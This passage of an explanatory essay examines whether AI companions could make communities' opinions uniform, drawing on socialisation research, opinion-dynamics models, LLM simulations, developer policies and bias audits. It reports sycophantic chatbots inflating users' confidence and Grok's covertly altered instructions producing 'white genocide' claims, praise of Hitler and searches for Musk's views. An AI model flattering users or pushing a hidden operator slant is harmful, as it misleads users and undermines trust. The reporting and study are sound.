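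In 1965 the political scientists Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi interviewed American pupils in their last year of high school, and their parents. Parents passed on their party loyalty more reliably than their other political views. On a scale where 0 means no match and 1 a perfect one, parents and children matched at 0.47 on party loyalty, about 0.3 on whether schools should hold prayers, and only 0.12 on how cynical they were about politics.

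Jennings and colleagues followed these families for decades. Parents passed on most when they cared about politics and expressed the same views year after year. Children resembled their parents less as they went through their twenties and their own views on current issues began to matter more. Parents often fail to pass on even their party affiliation. Ojeda and Hatemi reported in 2015 that more than half of American children either misjudge their parents' party or reject it.

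A companion whose operator had written its opinions could avoid some of these failures. It would give the same signals every day, always be available to talk, and make its opinions clear to the child. Barnes was worried about this kind of faithful transmission.

Part of the match between parents and children is genetic, and twin studies try to separate this from upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in their opinions, genes are the likely reason. In the simplest version, with the twins' similarity measured as a correlation, the calculation is:

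influence of genes = 2 × (identical twins' correlation − fraternal twins' correlation)

influence of shared upbringing = identical twins' correlation − influence of genes

If the correlations were a hypothetical 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins, genes would account for 40% of the differences between people and shared upbringing for 20%. The remaining 40% would come from experiences the twins didn't share and from measurement error.

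Alford, Funk and Hibbing applied this method to thousands of American twins in 2005. Across 28 political issues, genes accounted for about 53% of the differences in opinion and shared upbringing for 11%. For party loyalty, genes accounted for 14% and upbringing for 41%. Critics reply that parents and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would make genes look more important than they are.

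These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a uniform upbringing could reduce disagreement. In the example about restricting cars, the variance within each community is 5. Suppose that every child in community A grew up with the same influences at home, and that this removed all the differences due to shared upbringing. If opinions about cars behave like opinions on the 28 issues, the variance would fall by 11%, to about 4.5. If they behave like party loyalty, it would fall by 41%, to about 3. Neighbours would still disagree, though noticeably less if the question had become a matter of party loyalty.

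The estimate could be too high or too low. Families in one community already bring up their children in fairly similar ways, so there may be less variation to remove than in a national sample. But the twins' homes differed only in the ways American homes did in the twentieth century, and none had a machine that talked to the child all day.

Adoption studies avoid the objection about twins, because adopted children share a home with their parents but not their genes. In 2021, Willoughby and colleagues compared 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were on average over 30. Both genes and upbringing had influenced most of the political attitudes they measured. Upbringing mattered most for whether people placed themselves on the left or right and for their views on equality, so some of what parents teach lasts into adulthood.

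### The years after leaving home

Hatemi and colleagues reported in 2009 that political differences between young people aged 9 to 17 came from their surroundings, and genes had no detectable role. The influence of the shared home grew through adolescence. Genes had a clear effect only in the early twenties, among people who had moved out. Living at home keeps children's opinions from shifting, and temperament and new company have more influence once they leave.

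In the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied how students' political views changed at Bennington College in Vermont. Most came from wealthy Republican families, but the college's teachers and older students were mostly liberal. In a mock vote before the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students chose the Republican candidate, compared with 15% of those in their last two years. When Newcomb traced former students about 25 years later, most had stayed liberal. Bennington was one small college and its students had chosen to go there, but larger surveys also suggest that political attitudes change most readily in late adolescence and early adulthood.

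A 19-year-old's AI companion may affect political opinions more than a 3-year-old's toy does. A toddler has no political views yet for a toy to influence, and still has fifteen years of parents, teachers and friends to come. Fear about companions still tends to focus on toddlers, because they are defenceless and first words seem fundamental.

The Bennington students left their parents behind when they went to college, but a student can take an AI companion along. The companion can remember what the student believed at twelve and talk to them every night. If opinions from home fade mainly because young people stop hearing them, a companion that kept repeating those opinions might preserve them. If they fade because people's own temperaments come to shape their views, a companion would probably make little difference, and a sycophantic one would change its views along with its user's.

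### The study that nobody could have done yet

No study can yet have followed a child from learning to speak with a toy that runs on a large language model to voting age, because such toys appeared only after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. A child who had one while learning to speak is unlikely to be older than about seven now. In *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) describe evidence on children's relationships with AI as scarce. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 reports on children and AI from leading organisations, and only about 5% of the research explored relationships and attachment. Shah and Murphy-Reuter call for studies that follow children over time. Their agenda covers trust and friendship but doesn't mention political or moral opinions.

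The evidence is piecemeal and comes from different children at different ages. Nine-month-olds learned sounds from a person, four-year-olds learned about Zarpies from a picture book, and six-year-olds believed what Alexa told them about fish. The idea that a single child would go through all these steps with one machine and adopt its opinions is an inference.

To test this properly, researchers would recruit families who don't yet own a companion, then give one to every family in some nurseries and to none in others. They would record the parents' views, so that they could tell whether a child's views had come to resemble the companion's or the parents'. Every year or two they would ask the children questions suited to their age, about fairness and strangers at four and about politics at sixteen, and measure how much the children in each nursery differed from each other. Some families would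 also have to give up the companion partway through, to show whether any influence lasts without it. Few parents would agree to all this, and the companion would be obsolete within a couple of years.

A smaller experiment, which would take an afternoon, could have an AI toy tell some children about Zarpies in general and others about individual Zarpies, while a parent or another child told a third group the same things. If four-year-olds learned as much about Zarpies from the toy as from a parent, a second experiment could have the parent contradict the toy and test which of them the children believed.

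## What do models of opinion formation predict?

The persuasion experiments measured how much one person's opinion changes after talking to one machine. In a community, that person then talks to neighbours, who change their own opinions and influence the person in turn. Researchers in opinion dynamics study this process mathematically. They give each imaginary person an opinion, usually a number, and a rule for revising it, then calculate everyone's final opinion. A model can show what its assumptions imply, but it can't show that they are true.

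### Two communities and one equation

In one of the oldest models, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, they nearly always end up agreeing. Real societies don't, so the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added a limit on others' influence. In their model, as the overview *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes it, each person has a private view that never changes and an expressed opinion that depends partly on that view and partly on what others express.

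This example returns to the two communities that disagree about restricting cars, with opinions now on a scale from 0 to 1. Private views average 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.2 in each. Before anyone has a companion, each person expresses an opinion halfway between their private view and the average opinion their community expresses. Expressed opinions therefore still average 0.4 and 0.6, but their standard deviation is 0.1 in each community.

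Then everyone gets a companion. These weights are invented:

final opinion = 0.2 × private view + 0.5 × community average + 0.3 × AI's position

The community average is itself the average of the final opinions we are trying to find. Averaging the equation over all members gives:

community average = 0.2 × average private view + 0.5 × community average + 0.3 × AI's position

Subtracting half the community average from both sides and doubling what is left gives:

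community average = 0.4 × average private view + 0.6 × AI's position

So an AI with a weight of 0.3 for each person has a weight of 0.6 for the community, because members hear it both directly and through neighbours who also listen to it. The direct effect is 0.3. Neighbours add half of that, 0.15, then half again, 0.075, and so on, until the total approaches 0.6. If A's companions take the position 0.1, A's average drops from 0.4 to 0.31 in the first round and 0.265 in the second, and settles at 0.22.

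Each person's final opinion differs from the community average by 0.2 times the distance between their private view and the average private view, because everything else that determines the opinion is the same for all members. Private views have a standard deviation of 0.2, so final opinions have a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

| What the AI does | Average in A | Average in B | Gap | Spread within each |
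|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| One AI per community, at 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| One AI for both, at 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Repeats each user's private view, at the expense of that view | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Repeats each user's private view, at the expense of the neighbours | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Giving each community its own AI produces the uniform opinion within communities that people worry about, even if the AI isn't extreme. If each AI simply repeated the average private view of its community's members, the gap between communities would stay at 0.2, but the spread within each would still fall to 0.04. If both communities shared one AI, nearly everyone would come to hold the same view.

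If the echo's weight of 0.3 comes out of the 0.5 that people gave their private view, nothing changes, because the remaining 0.2 and the echo's 0.3 still give that view a total of 0.5. If the 0.3 comes out of the weight they gave their neighbours instead, their private view has a total weight of 0.8, and the spread rises to 0.16.

In this model, the spread of opinion within a community depends only on the weight people give their private views. Suppose the companions at 0.1 and 0.9 took their 0.3 weight from the community's share, leaving 0.2 for the community and 0.5 for the private view. The community averages would still move apart, to about 0.29 and 0.71, but the spread within each community would stay at 0.1. Neighbours become more alike only if people consult the AI instead of making up their own minds. If they consult it instead of talking to each other, the communities move apart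 without becoming more uniform. Surveys measure how much time teenagers spend with friends and with companions, which bears on whether AI replaces conversation, but they provide much less evidence on whether it replaces independent judgment.

The effects are also uneven when only half of each community has the companion. With the original weights, the averages become 0.31 and 0.69. The gap between the communities nearly doubles, to 0.38, but the spread within each falls only from 0.1 to about 0.09, partly because users and non-users now disagree with each other. The average among non-users in A moves from 0.4 to 0.355 even though they never talk to the AI. The feed experiments would have missed this kind of indirect effect.

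A weight of 0.3 is probably far too high for an ordinary assistant, because its passing remarks changed people's minds little and much of the effect of open conversations faded within a month. If the AI's weight is 0.05, taken from the weight on the private view, the gap grows only from 0.2 to 0.26 and the spread falls from 0.1 to 0.09.

The model also treats private views as permanent, so it predicts uniformity only in what people express. If the AI disappeared, the old disagreements would return. Young children are an exception, because they have few views to return to. Suppose the next generation in A took its parents' expressed opinions as its own private views. With the same companions, its average would be about 0.15 and its spread 0.008, so A would be almost unanimous. But under the same assumption, the spread would halve every generation even without AI, and real communities would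 have run out of disagreement long ago. Something keeps replenishing it, most likely temperament and contact with outsiders. The equation doesn't show whether a companion would weaken either of these.

The equation also leaves out confidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers people who reason perfectly but don't realise that their chatbot picks examples to fit what they already think. On average, their beliefs don't move, but each person becomes surer of them. In a related model by Conlon and Schwardmann, two users who start on opposite sides converge less if they underestimate how much the AI flatters them, because they mistake some of the flattery for evidence.

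### The AI as an invisible neighbour

The equation also fits AI other than companions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model to study software that edits people's posts before others read them. Each edit moves a post part of the way towards a position the AI treats as neutral. If people give 0.2 of the weight to their private view and 0.8 to the posts they read, and the AI moves each post 37.5% of the way to its own position, the AI ends up with 0.3 of the weight and the neighbours' real opinions with 0.5. These are the same weights as in the example above, even though nobody here has talked to an AI about cars. The researchers call the AI an "invisible neighbor" that influences everyone and whose position never changes.

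They also worked out that the final shift is larger than the bias in the edits when people give more weight to what is left of their neighbours' real opinions than to their own private view. In the example, the edits would move A's average post by 0.1125, but the final average moves by 0.18, or 1.6 times as much. They then simulated opinions on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with 60% using the AI, and the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias in the edits.

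The simulations used biases measured in real models. The team asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). When Google's Gemma improved posts, it made them more favourable on every topic except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of this shift may reflect a preference for positive wording rather than a political slant. The models had broadly similar biases, which correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions they gave when asked. For example, the models gave favourable opinions of atheism but tended to make people's posts less favourable to it.

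The team studied a real product, X's "Explain this post" button, which prompts the chatbot Grok to give background. They gave Grok 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, using X's published instructions, and classified the 1,170 statements it produced. For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% of the statements supported the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. Most of the difference came from one of X's four guidelines, which calls for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, the bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

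The audit shows that one sentence from an operator can tilt an AI's output on abortion, but it did not measure readers' opinions. Everyone on X gets the same button, so such a tilt is closer to the single AI at 0.5 in the table than to one AI per community. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, the weight people give the AI also comes out of the weight they give their neighbours, so in a community where everyone hears everyone else, the AI would move the average opinion without changing the spread.

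Whether an AI can polarize communities depends on whether it rewrites messages before sending them out or adapts them to whoever receives them, according to Michaud and Jansson (2026), in *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*. When two groups mix completely, they read the same mixture of posts, and rewriting the posts before they go out can't change that. Adapting the posts to each reader can make the groups read different things, so their opinions can diverge even though they mix completely.

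Tailoring a message to each group isn't enough by itself to widen a small gap between them. In the simplest version of Michaud and Jansson's model, one number from 0 to 1 measures how strongly the message is tailored, and a second measures how much it exaggerates the position behind it. The gap grows only if the product of the two is greater than 1, so a message tailored at half strength would have to be more than twice as extreme as the opinions it draws on. This fits the earlier finding that, under averaging, a chatbot that merely leans towards its user can't make the user more extreme. The model gives each group a single opinion, so it doesn't cover disagreement within a group.

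### How groups stayed different before AI

*The Dissemination of Culture* (Axelrod, 1997) offers an explanation of why people who influence each other all the time haven't become one culture. In its model, each person lives at a fixed place and has several features, such as religion, diet and music, with several possible traits for each. The more traits two neighbours share, the more likely they are to interact, and when they do, one copies a trait from the other. Neighbours who match on one feature out of three interact a third of the time they meet. After one copies the other, they match on two, so they interact more often and soon become identical. Neighbours with nothing in common never interact, so they can remain different.

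All influence in Axelrod's model makes people more alike, yet the model often ends with several regions that are uniform inside and completely different from each other. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* proves mathematically that the model always eventually stops changing. Its final state depends on the starting point and on chance. Slides from the Spanish physics institute IFISC cite a 1998 finding that a single culture always takes over if the rule about similarity is removed.

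Later researchers found that the separate regions collapse into one culture if people occasionally change a trait at random. *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (Flache and Macy, 2011) explains that this happens because a chance similarity reopens contact across a border. Diversity survives much better when people respond to several neighbours at once instead of copying one at a time. Someone who picks up a foreign trait is then surrounded by people who don't share it, and gives it up. Flache and Macy conclude that cultures may stay distinct because they can discourage experiments.

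Nobody seems to have added a companion to Axelrod's model, but the effects of two kinds are easy to guess. A general assistant has something in common with almost everybody, so it would keep passing on foreign traits, the kind of disturbance that dissolves borders between communities. A companion that a community had given its own traits would act as a permanent extra neighbour who disapproves of foreign habits.

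Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, start from a different habit, a tendency to copy the majority more often than its size would justify. Suppose 60% of adults in one village think it wrong to work on Sundays, and 40% in another. If every child copies one adult at random, the percentages stay roughly where they are. If every child instead asks three adults and goes with the majority, the chance of adopting the Sunday rule in the first village is:

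0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The share rises to about 65% in the first generation, 72% in the second and 80% in the third, and passes 99% in the sixth. In the other village, it falls below 1% just as fast. The villages began with only a slight difference between them and plenty of disagreement within each, but end up nearly unanimous on opposite sides. Even if a tenth of each village moved to the other every generation, the shares would settle at about 85% and 15%.

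Of the classic models, this one comes closest to the worry about companions, and it needs neither persuasion nor technology. It suggests checking whether a chatbot tells children how opinion is divided or just gives them the majority's answer. A chatbot that gave every child the majority's answer would be more conformist than the children who ask three adults, because it would bring the first village to unanimity in a single generation if they all believed it. If it said "six in ten people here think so" instead, children would also learn that four in ten don't.

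The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, in work published from 2000 onwards, looked at what parents do about it. In their model, parents want children to share their traits and can spend effort on making it happen. If the effort fails, the child picks up a trait from somebody in the wider society:

chance that the child keeps the parents' trait = chance that the parents succeed + chance that they fail × share of society with the trait

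If 20% of a society holds a faith and parents in that group succeed in passing it on half the time, their children keep it with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, because children whose parents fail can still pick it up from the rest of society. If parents in the other 80% succeed just as often, 90% of their children turn out like them. Minority parents therefore have more reason to make an effort, and that extra effort can stop the minority from disappearing.

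A companion that taught the parents' faith would make it easier to pass on. If it raised the chance that the parents' teaching succeeds to 90%, 92% of the minority's children would keep the faith, a gain of 32 percentage points, compared with a gain of 8 points for the majority. So small, distinct communities should want such companions most, as Shlegeris and Barnes also expected for other reasons. But if children of every background pick up what their parents failed to teach from the same general chatbot, that chatbot takes the role of the wider society in the model, and the minority may shrink. In both cases the model covers only whether a trait survives, and members of a faith that survives can still disagree about nearly everything else.

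### When the AI learns from its users

In the models so far, the AI's position is fixed. Real chatbots change as developers retrain them on what users write and prefer, so a chatbot could end up repeating a community's own opinions back to it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this feedback loop could trap a population in a false belief that later evidence can hardly change.

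In their model, everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown quantity and keeps making imperfect measurements of it. They tell the AI what they believe, the AI combines the answers, and they take its summary as independent evidence. It isn't, because their own earlier beliefs are in it. A man who tells the AI that the river is rising, and hears from it a week later that the river is rising, counts his own opinion twice. The AI then learns from his increased confidence. The group is bound to settle on a false value, with great confidence, if

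number of users × AI's trust in each user × users' trust in the AI > 1

Trust in this model is the weight that the users and the AI give to each other's stated certainty. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in both directions is enough that the group can settle on a false belief. Below that threshold, the measurements outweigh this influence and everyone finds the truth.

With millions of users, the condition is easy to meet only if the AI trusts each user as much as it would in a small group. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. If the AI divided a fixed amount of trust among all its users, the number of users would cancel out of the formula. The model also implies that separate communities, each with its own AI, could settle on different errors, because each would run its own loop.

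The team looked for signs of this in nearly 838,000 conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures suggested a decline after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

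The researchers call this early evidence, which seems right, because the topics people raise with a chatbot don't show what they think about those topics. A student who asks about abortion in March and only about spreadsheets in April may hold the same view of abortion in both months.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) partly favours local AI. It extends DeGroot's model with an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. In one version, a majority and a minority each talk mostly among themselves. If a single AI for everyone updates too quickly, it trains on beliefs it has just influenced, and no weighting of its training data can reliably make people learn better than they would without AI. Training that favours the majority harms learning more as the two groups become more separate. Several local AIs, each trained on the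 beliefs of people who know about a particular topic, reliably improve what people learn.

These local AIs are more like a good town newspaper than a partisan companion, and the society they serve stays connected. In the model with a single AI, DeGroot's rule guarantees that everyone ends up agreeing, whatever the AI does. The AI changes how close the shared belief is to the truth and whose information counts most. The model therefore can't predict two communities that continue to disagree, but it does give a reason not to assume that one AI for everybody is the safe alternative.

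Most models of how flattering chatbots lead people into delusion leave out the influence of neighbours. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) includes it. In its simulations, a society in which everyone's AI reinforces a false belief keeps that belief, but a small number of very well-connected "teachers" who learn the truth can correct the rest. If the teachers start out as wrong as everybody else, a few who learn quickly do better than many who learn slowly. The calculation assumes that people conform strongly enough to stay close to the average, so it can't be used to predict whether a community would become uniform. It does show that a lot could depend on whether well-connected people, such as a pastor or head teacher, believe their own AI companions.

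### Simulated people

Some researchers now simulate people with language models instead of numbers, so that the simulated people can exchange arguments. Grisold and Schneider (2026) ran 50,000 group discussions this way in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*. The simulated people used a five-point scale to rate controversial statements, such as that parents should be allowed to genetically modify their unborn children. Over seven rounds, they exchanged ratings and short reasons with each other and, in most versions, with a chatbot. Some groups had four very similar members, and others had seven members who were more varied. The researchers instructed the chatbot to agree, disagree or stay neutral, and gave it either no information about the person, the person's last answer, or a profile with details such as religion.

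The researchers measured how far a chatbot moved the final average rating, compared with the same discussions without one. In the varied groups, a neutral chatbot that knew nothing about its users moved the average by 0.069 points, and a disagreeing one moved it by 0.123. When the disagreeing chatbot had a profile of the user, it moved the average by 0.211. Knowing the person's last answer helped much less than knowing the profile. In the similar groups, the neutral chatbot moved the average by 0.123, nearly twice as much as in the varied groups. Grisold and Schneider suggest that like-minded people push each other towards extremes and that a neutral chatbot interrupts this.

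If that is right, an ordinary assistant would have the largest moderating effect on the communities that most need it. But the published measure gives the size of a change and not its direction, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't confirm that the groups became more moderate. Random rises and falls both count as positive differences, so they don't cancel out, and some of the smaller effects may be noise. Like the feed experiments, the measure compares averages, so it would miss a fall in the spread of opinion.

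In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 simulated people, including nurses, accountants and shop owners, discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or left-right politics for ten rounds. The variance in their opinions fell by an average of 70% to 86%, depending on who could read whose messages. In 53 of 108 discussions, everyone who still had a position ended up on the same side.

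The team also ran each simulated person alone, with nothing to read except their own previous statement. The variance still fell by 44%, mostly by the second round, because the simulated people were drifting back to what the underlying model tends to say. Without this comparison, researchers simulating AI companions could easily mistake the drift for social influence. When Qiu and colleagues had 100 simulated people consult an AI authority that summarised the group's views, the simulated people converged near one extreme on all four topics tested. Some of that convergence may have the same cause.

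One of Fadel and colleagues' networks had two communities, and about four-fifths of the links connected members of the same community. The communities began with similar mixtures of opinion, and the difference between them was clearly larger than chance would produce in only one of 36 discussions. In nine, everyone in both communities ended up with the same position. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) found in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* that distinct opinions could survive if simulated people were linked mainly to others who already agreed with them. The outcome also depended heavily on which language model played the people. In their study, the simulated people discussed whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners replace every plank, a question that has split few real communities.

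Fadel and colleagues warn that their results are about "prompted language models, not people", and this limitation is more serious for this subject than for most. Language models often give only a group's average view, which builds in the uniformity that the simulation is supposed to test for. Simulated people also have nothing to lose, and they can't fear a mother's disappointment, keep a doubt to themselves for ten years or move to another town.

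## Who decides which opinions an AI voices?

In the averaging example, companions moved two communities' opinions apart when each community had its own AI, and closer together when they shared one. So the worry applies only if somebody gives one community's AI different opinions from the next community's, and people use the AI meant for them. Developers, the operators who build apps on their models, governments and parents all have some power to make the AIs' opinions differ. Whether people use the AI meant for them depends on what they choose.

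### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the principles they want their models to follow. Under Anthropic's document, which it calls Claude's constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on politics, use neutral terms, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and generally not volunteer political opinions. Anthropic reasons that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and it wants to avoid "a homogenization of views".

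Operators can change these defaults. Anthropic explains in a footnote to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that customers who build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy. A Catholic publisher could therefore give Claude a new name, a personality and a Catholic point of view, but could not have the persona claim to be human to someone who sincerely asks, or give users false information that could deceive them.

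Those limits would matter to the closed communities that Shlegeris imagined. An operator may tell Claude to decline certain questions. Claude may also answer within a framework whose assumptions are obvious, as when it explains what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. A Bible-study app could presumably explain what a church teaches about the age of the Earth and refuse to discuss geology. But if a pupil sincerely asked how old the Earth really is, the rules seem to forbid a false answer. A community would therefore find it easier to have Claude avoid a subject than lie about it, and for many communities that might be enough.

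OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which gives priority to OpenAI's own instructions, then to those of developers who build on its models, then to those of users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a few hard rules bind everyone, but objectivity is only a default, and users and developers can change the model's point of view if they do so explicitly. OpenAI thinks this requirement keeps the change visible, but when a developer writes the instruction, the person using the app may not see it.

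OpenAI has promised never to use such instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but the promise doesn't cover other companies' apps. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says that ChatGPT's settings change how it communicates facts, not the facts themselves, but the 2026 post allows for users who explicitly ask for "a different factual stance".

Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the changes. The company has also consulted outsiders. It asked people to rank four replies to the same prompt, then had a model rank them according to the Model Spec's rules. That model had itself learned from human preferences, so a match between the rankings could come partly from its training and not just from the rules.

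OpenAI's reason for letting people override the defaults is that it would otherwise have to decide for everyone what is good for society. This is a fair point, and a company that doesn't want to make the whole world think alike has good reason to let customers change its AI's opinions. But doing so also lets each community have an AI that shares its opinions.

ChatGPT may also adapt its answers to a user's views without an explicit instruction. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) invented two Americans with opposite views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes. They gave ChatGPT these views without naming a party, then asked it eight questions about other subjects. Its answers used "economy" and "local" more often for the conservative character, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the liberal one. Views stored in ChatGPT's memory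 had much the same effect as views typed into its settings.

The study was small and covered one model, and the differences were largely in reasoning and vocabulary. Still, ChatGPT had only four of each character's opinions and filled in the rest of a party's outlook. An AI that does this could end up answering the group instead of the person. Repeating an opinion ten times didn't make ChatGPT remember it, but discussing the reasons for some opinions did, and people often discuss their reasons with AI companions.

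### How the companies measure even-handedness

Anthropic tests for political bias with pairs of requests, such as one from each side of the American argument over healthcare. A second model compares the replies. A model would get a low mark for writing three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and covered leading models of late 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

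A Claude model did the grading, which is an obvious reason for suspicion. However, GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness matched the Claude model's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published the results while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", so the company had political reasons to want a good score.

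OpenAI wrote about 500 questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), covering 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. A model then graded the replies for five faults, including dismissing the user's view, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own and amplifying the user's anger. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. The models stayed close to objective on calmly worded questions and were more biased on angry ones, especially angry liberal ones.

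OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That total includes replies about recipes, spreadsheets and everything else people ask about, so the share could be much higher among political replies. If, hypothetically, one reply in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of the political replies could be biased.

Both tests examine a chatbot's default behavior, so neither covers an app whose operator has chosen a side. Anthropic looked at only one reply to one short prompt, so its results may not hold after a year of friendship. A high score for even-handedness is also less reassuring than it seems, because a model that argues equally well for either side would suit two hostile communities that each want an advocate.

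### One line in Grok's instructions

Grok scored almost perfectly on Anthropic's test in a year when its maker, xAI, repeatedly adjusted its opinions. At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the chatbot's instructions, according to a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One person had asked about a baseball player's statistics. Another had asked how often the television channel HBO had changed its name, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025).

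xAI called the change unauthorised. *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the company admitted someone had got around its review process and promised to publish Grok's instructions and monitor the chatbot day and night. The company had given a similar explanation three months earlier, when Grok briefly blocked results accusing Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made that change without approval.

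The official changes to Grok in July 2025 included a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper then put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the extract in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

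After xAI instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect", it praised Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the chatbot. The company also admitted that Grok 4 sometimes looked up what Musk had said when users asked for its opinion. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI rewrote the instructions to stop this.

A few sentences of instructions can evidently shift a chatbot's politics within days, at almost no cost. The version of Grok sold to businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave answers about as neutral as ChatGPT's or Gemini's. But such instructions are imprecise. Many answers moved opposite to the direction Musk wanted, and some of the others caused a scandal.

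These are also only the changes that outsiders noticed. Most apps keep their instructions private. Publishing them helps because reporters and researchers can rerun them, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did when they traced a slant on abortion to a single guideline.

### Governments as editors

In China, the law partly decides which opinions an AI voices. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbids them to incite the overthrow of the socialist system. Five agencies also issued rules specifically for AI that offers continuing emotional interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

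Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes China's requirements for companion makers. Their products may not violate socialist core values, conduct illegal religious activities or promote "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Training data must also fit socialist core values. Companies have to submit a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach a million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Fines reach only about $30,000, but the authorities can shut a service down.

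China's rules also forbid companions to cater to users excessively, which should make them less likely to echo each user's opinions. On subjects the state cares about, every companion in the country must stay within the same limits, whatever its user thinks. Opinion could therefore become uniform across the whole country, and a congregation or region that wanted its own dissenting AI could not legally have one.

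Products can also carry such positions abroad. In December 2025, NBC News tested Miiloo, a Chinese-made AI toy sold to American families, and the toy insisted that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. China's companion rules cover services offered to the public in China, and Latham & Watkins thinks they probably don't apply to providers abroad. So the answer may have come from the underlying model, without anyone deciding what American children should hear about Taiwan. The reporters asked pointed questions, though, and few small children will bring up Taiwan.

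The United States has instead used its power as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued instructions to agencies that December. The order doesn't regulate what companies offer the public, but a company that sells similar models to the government and the public may prefer not to maintain versions with different politics. The order's standard of neutrality is contested, since it lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. If the order affects ordinary chatbots at all, it will probably make them more alike.

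In December 2025, El Salvador's government and xAI announced a plan to give more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools a tutor based on Grok within two years. Using a single tutor nationwide would tend to reduce differences of opinion between Salvadoran towns. Whoever writes the tutor's instructions could also change overnight what a million children hear, and changes to Grok's instructions had gone badly wrong in the months before the announcement.

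### Congregations, parties and parents

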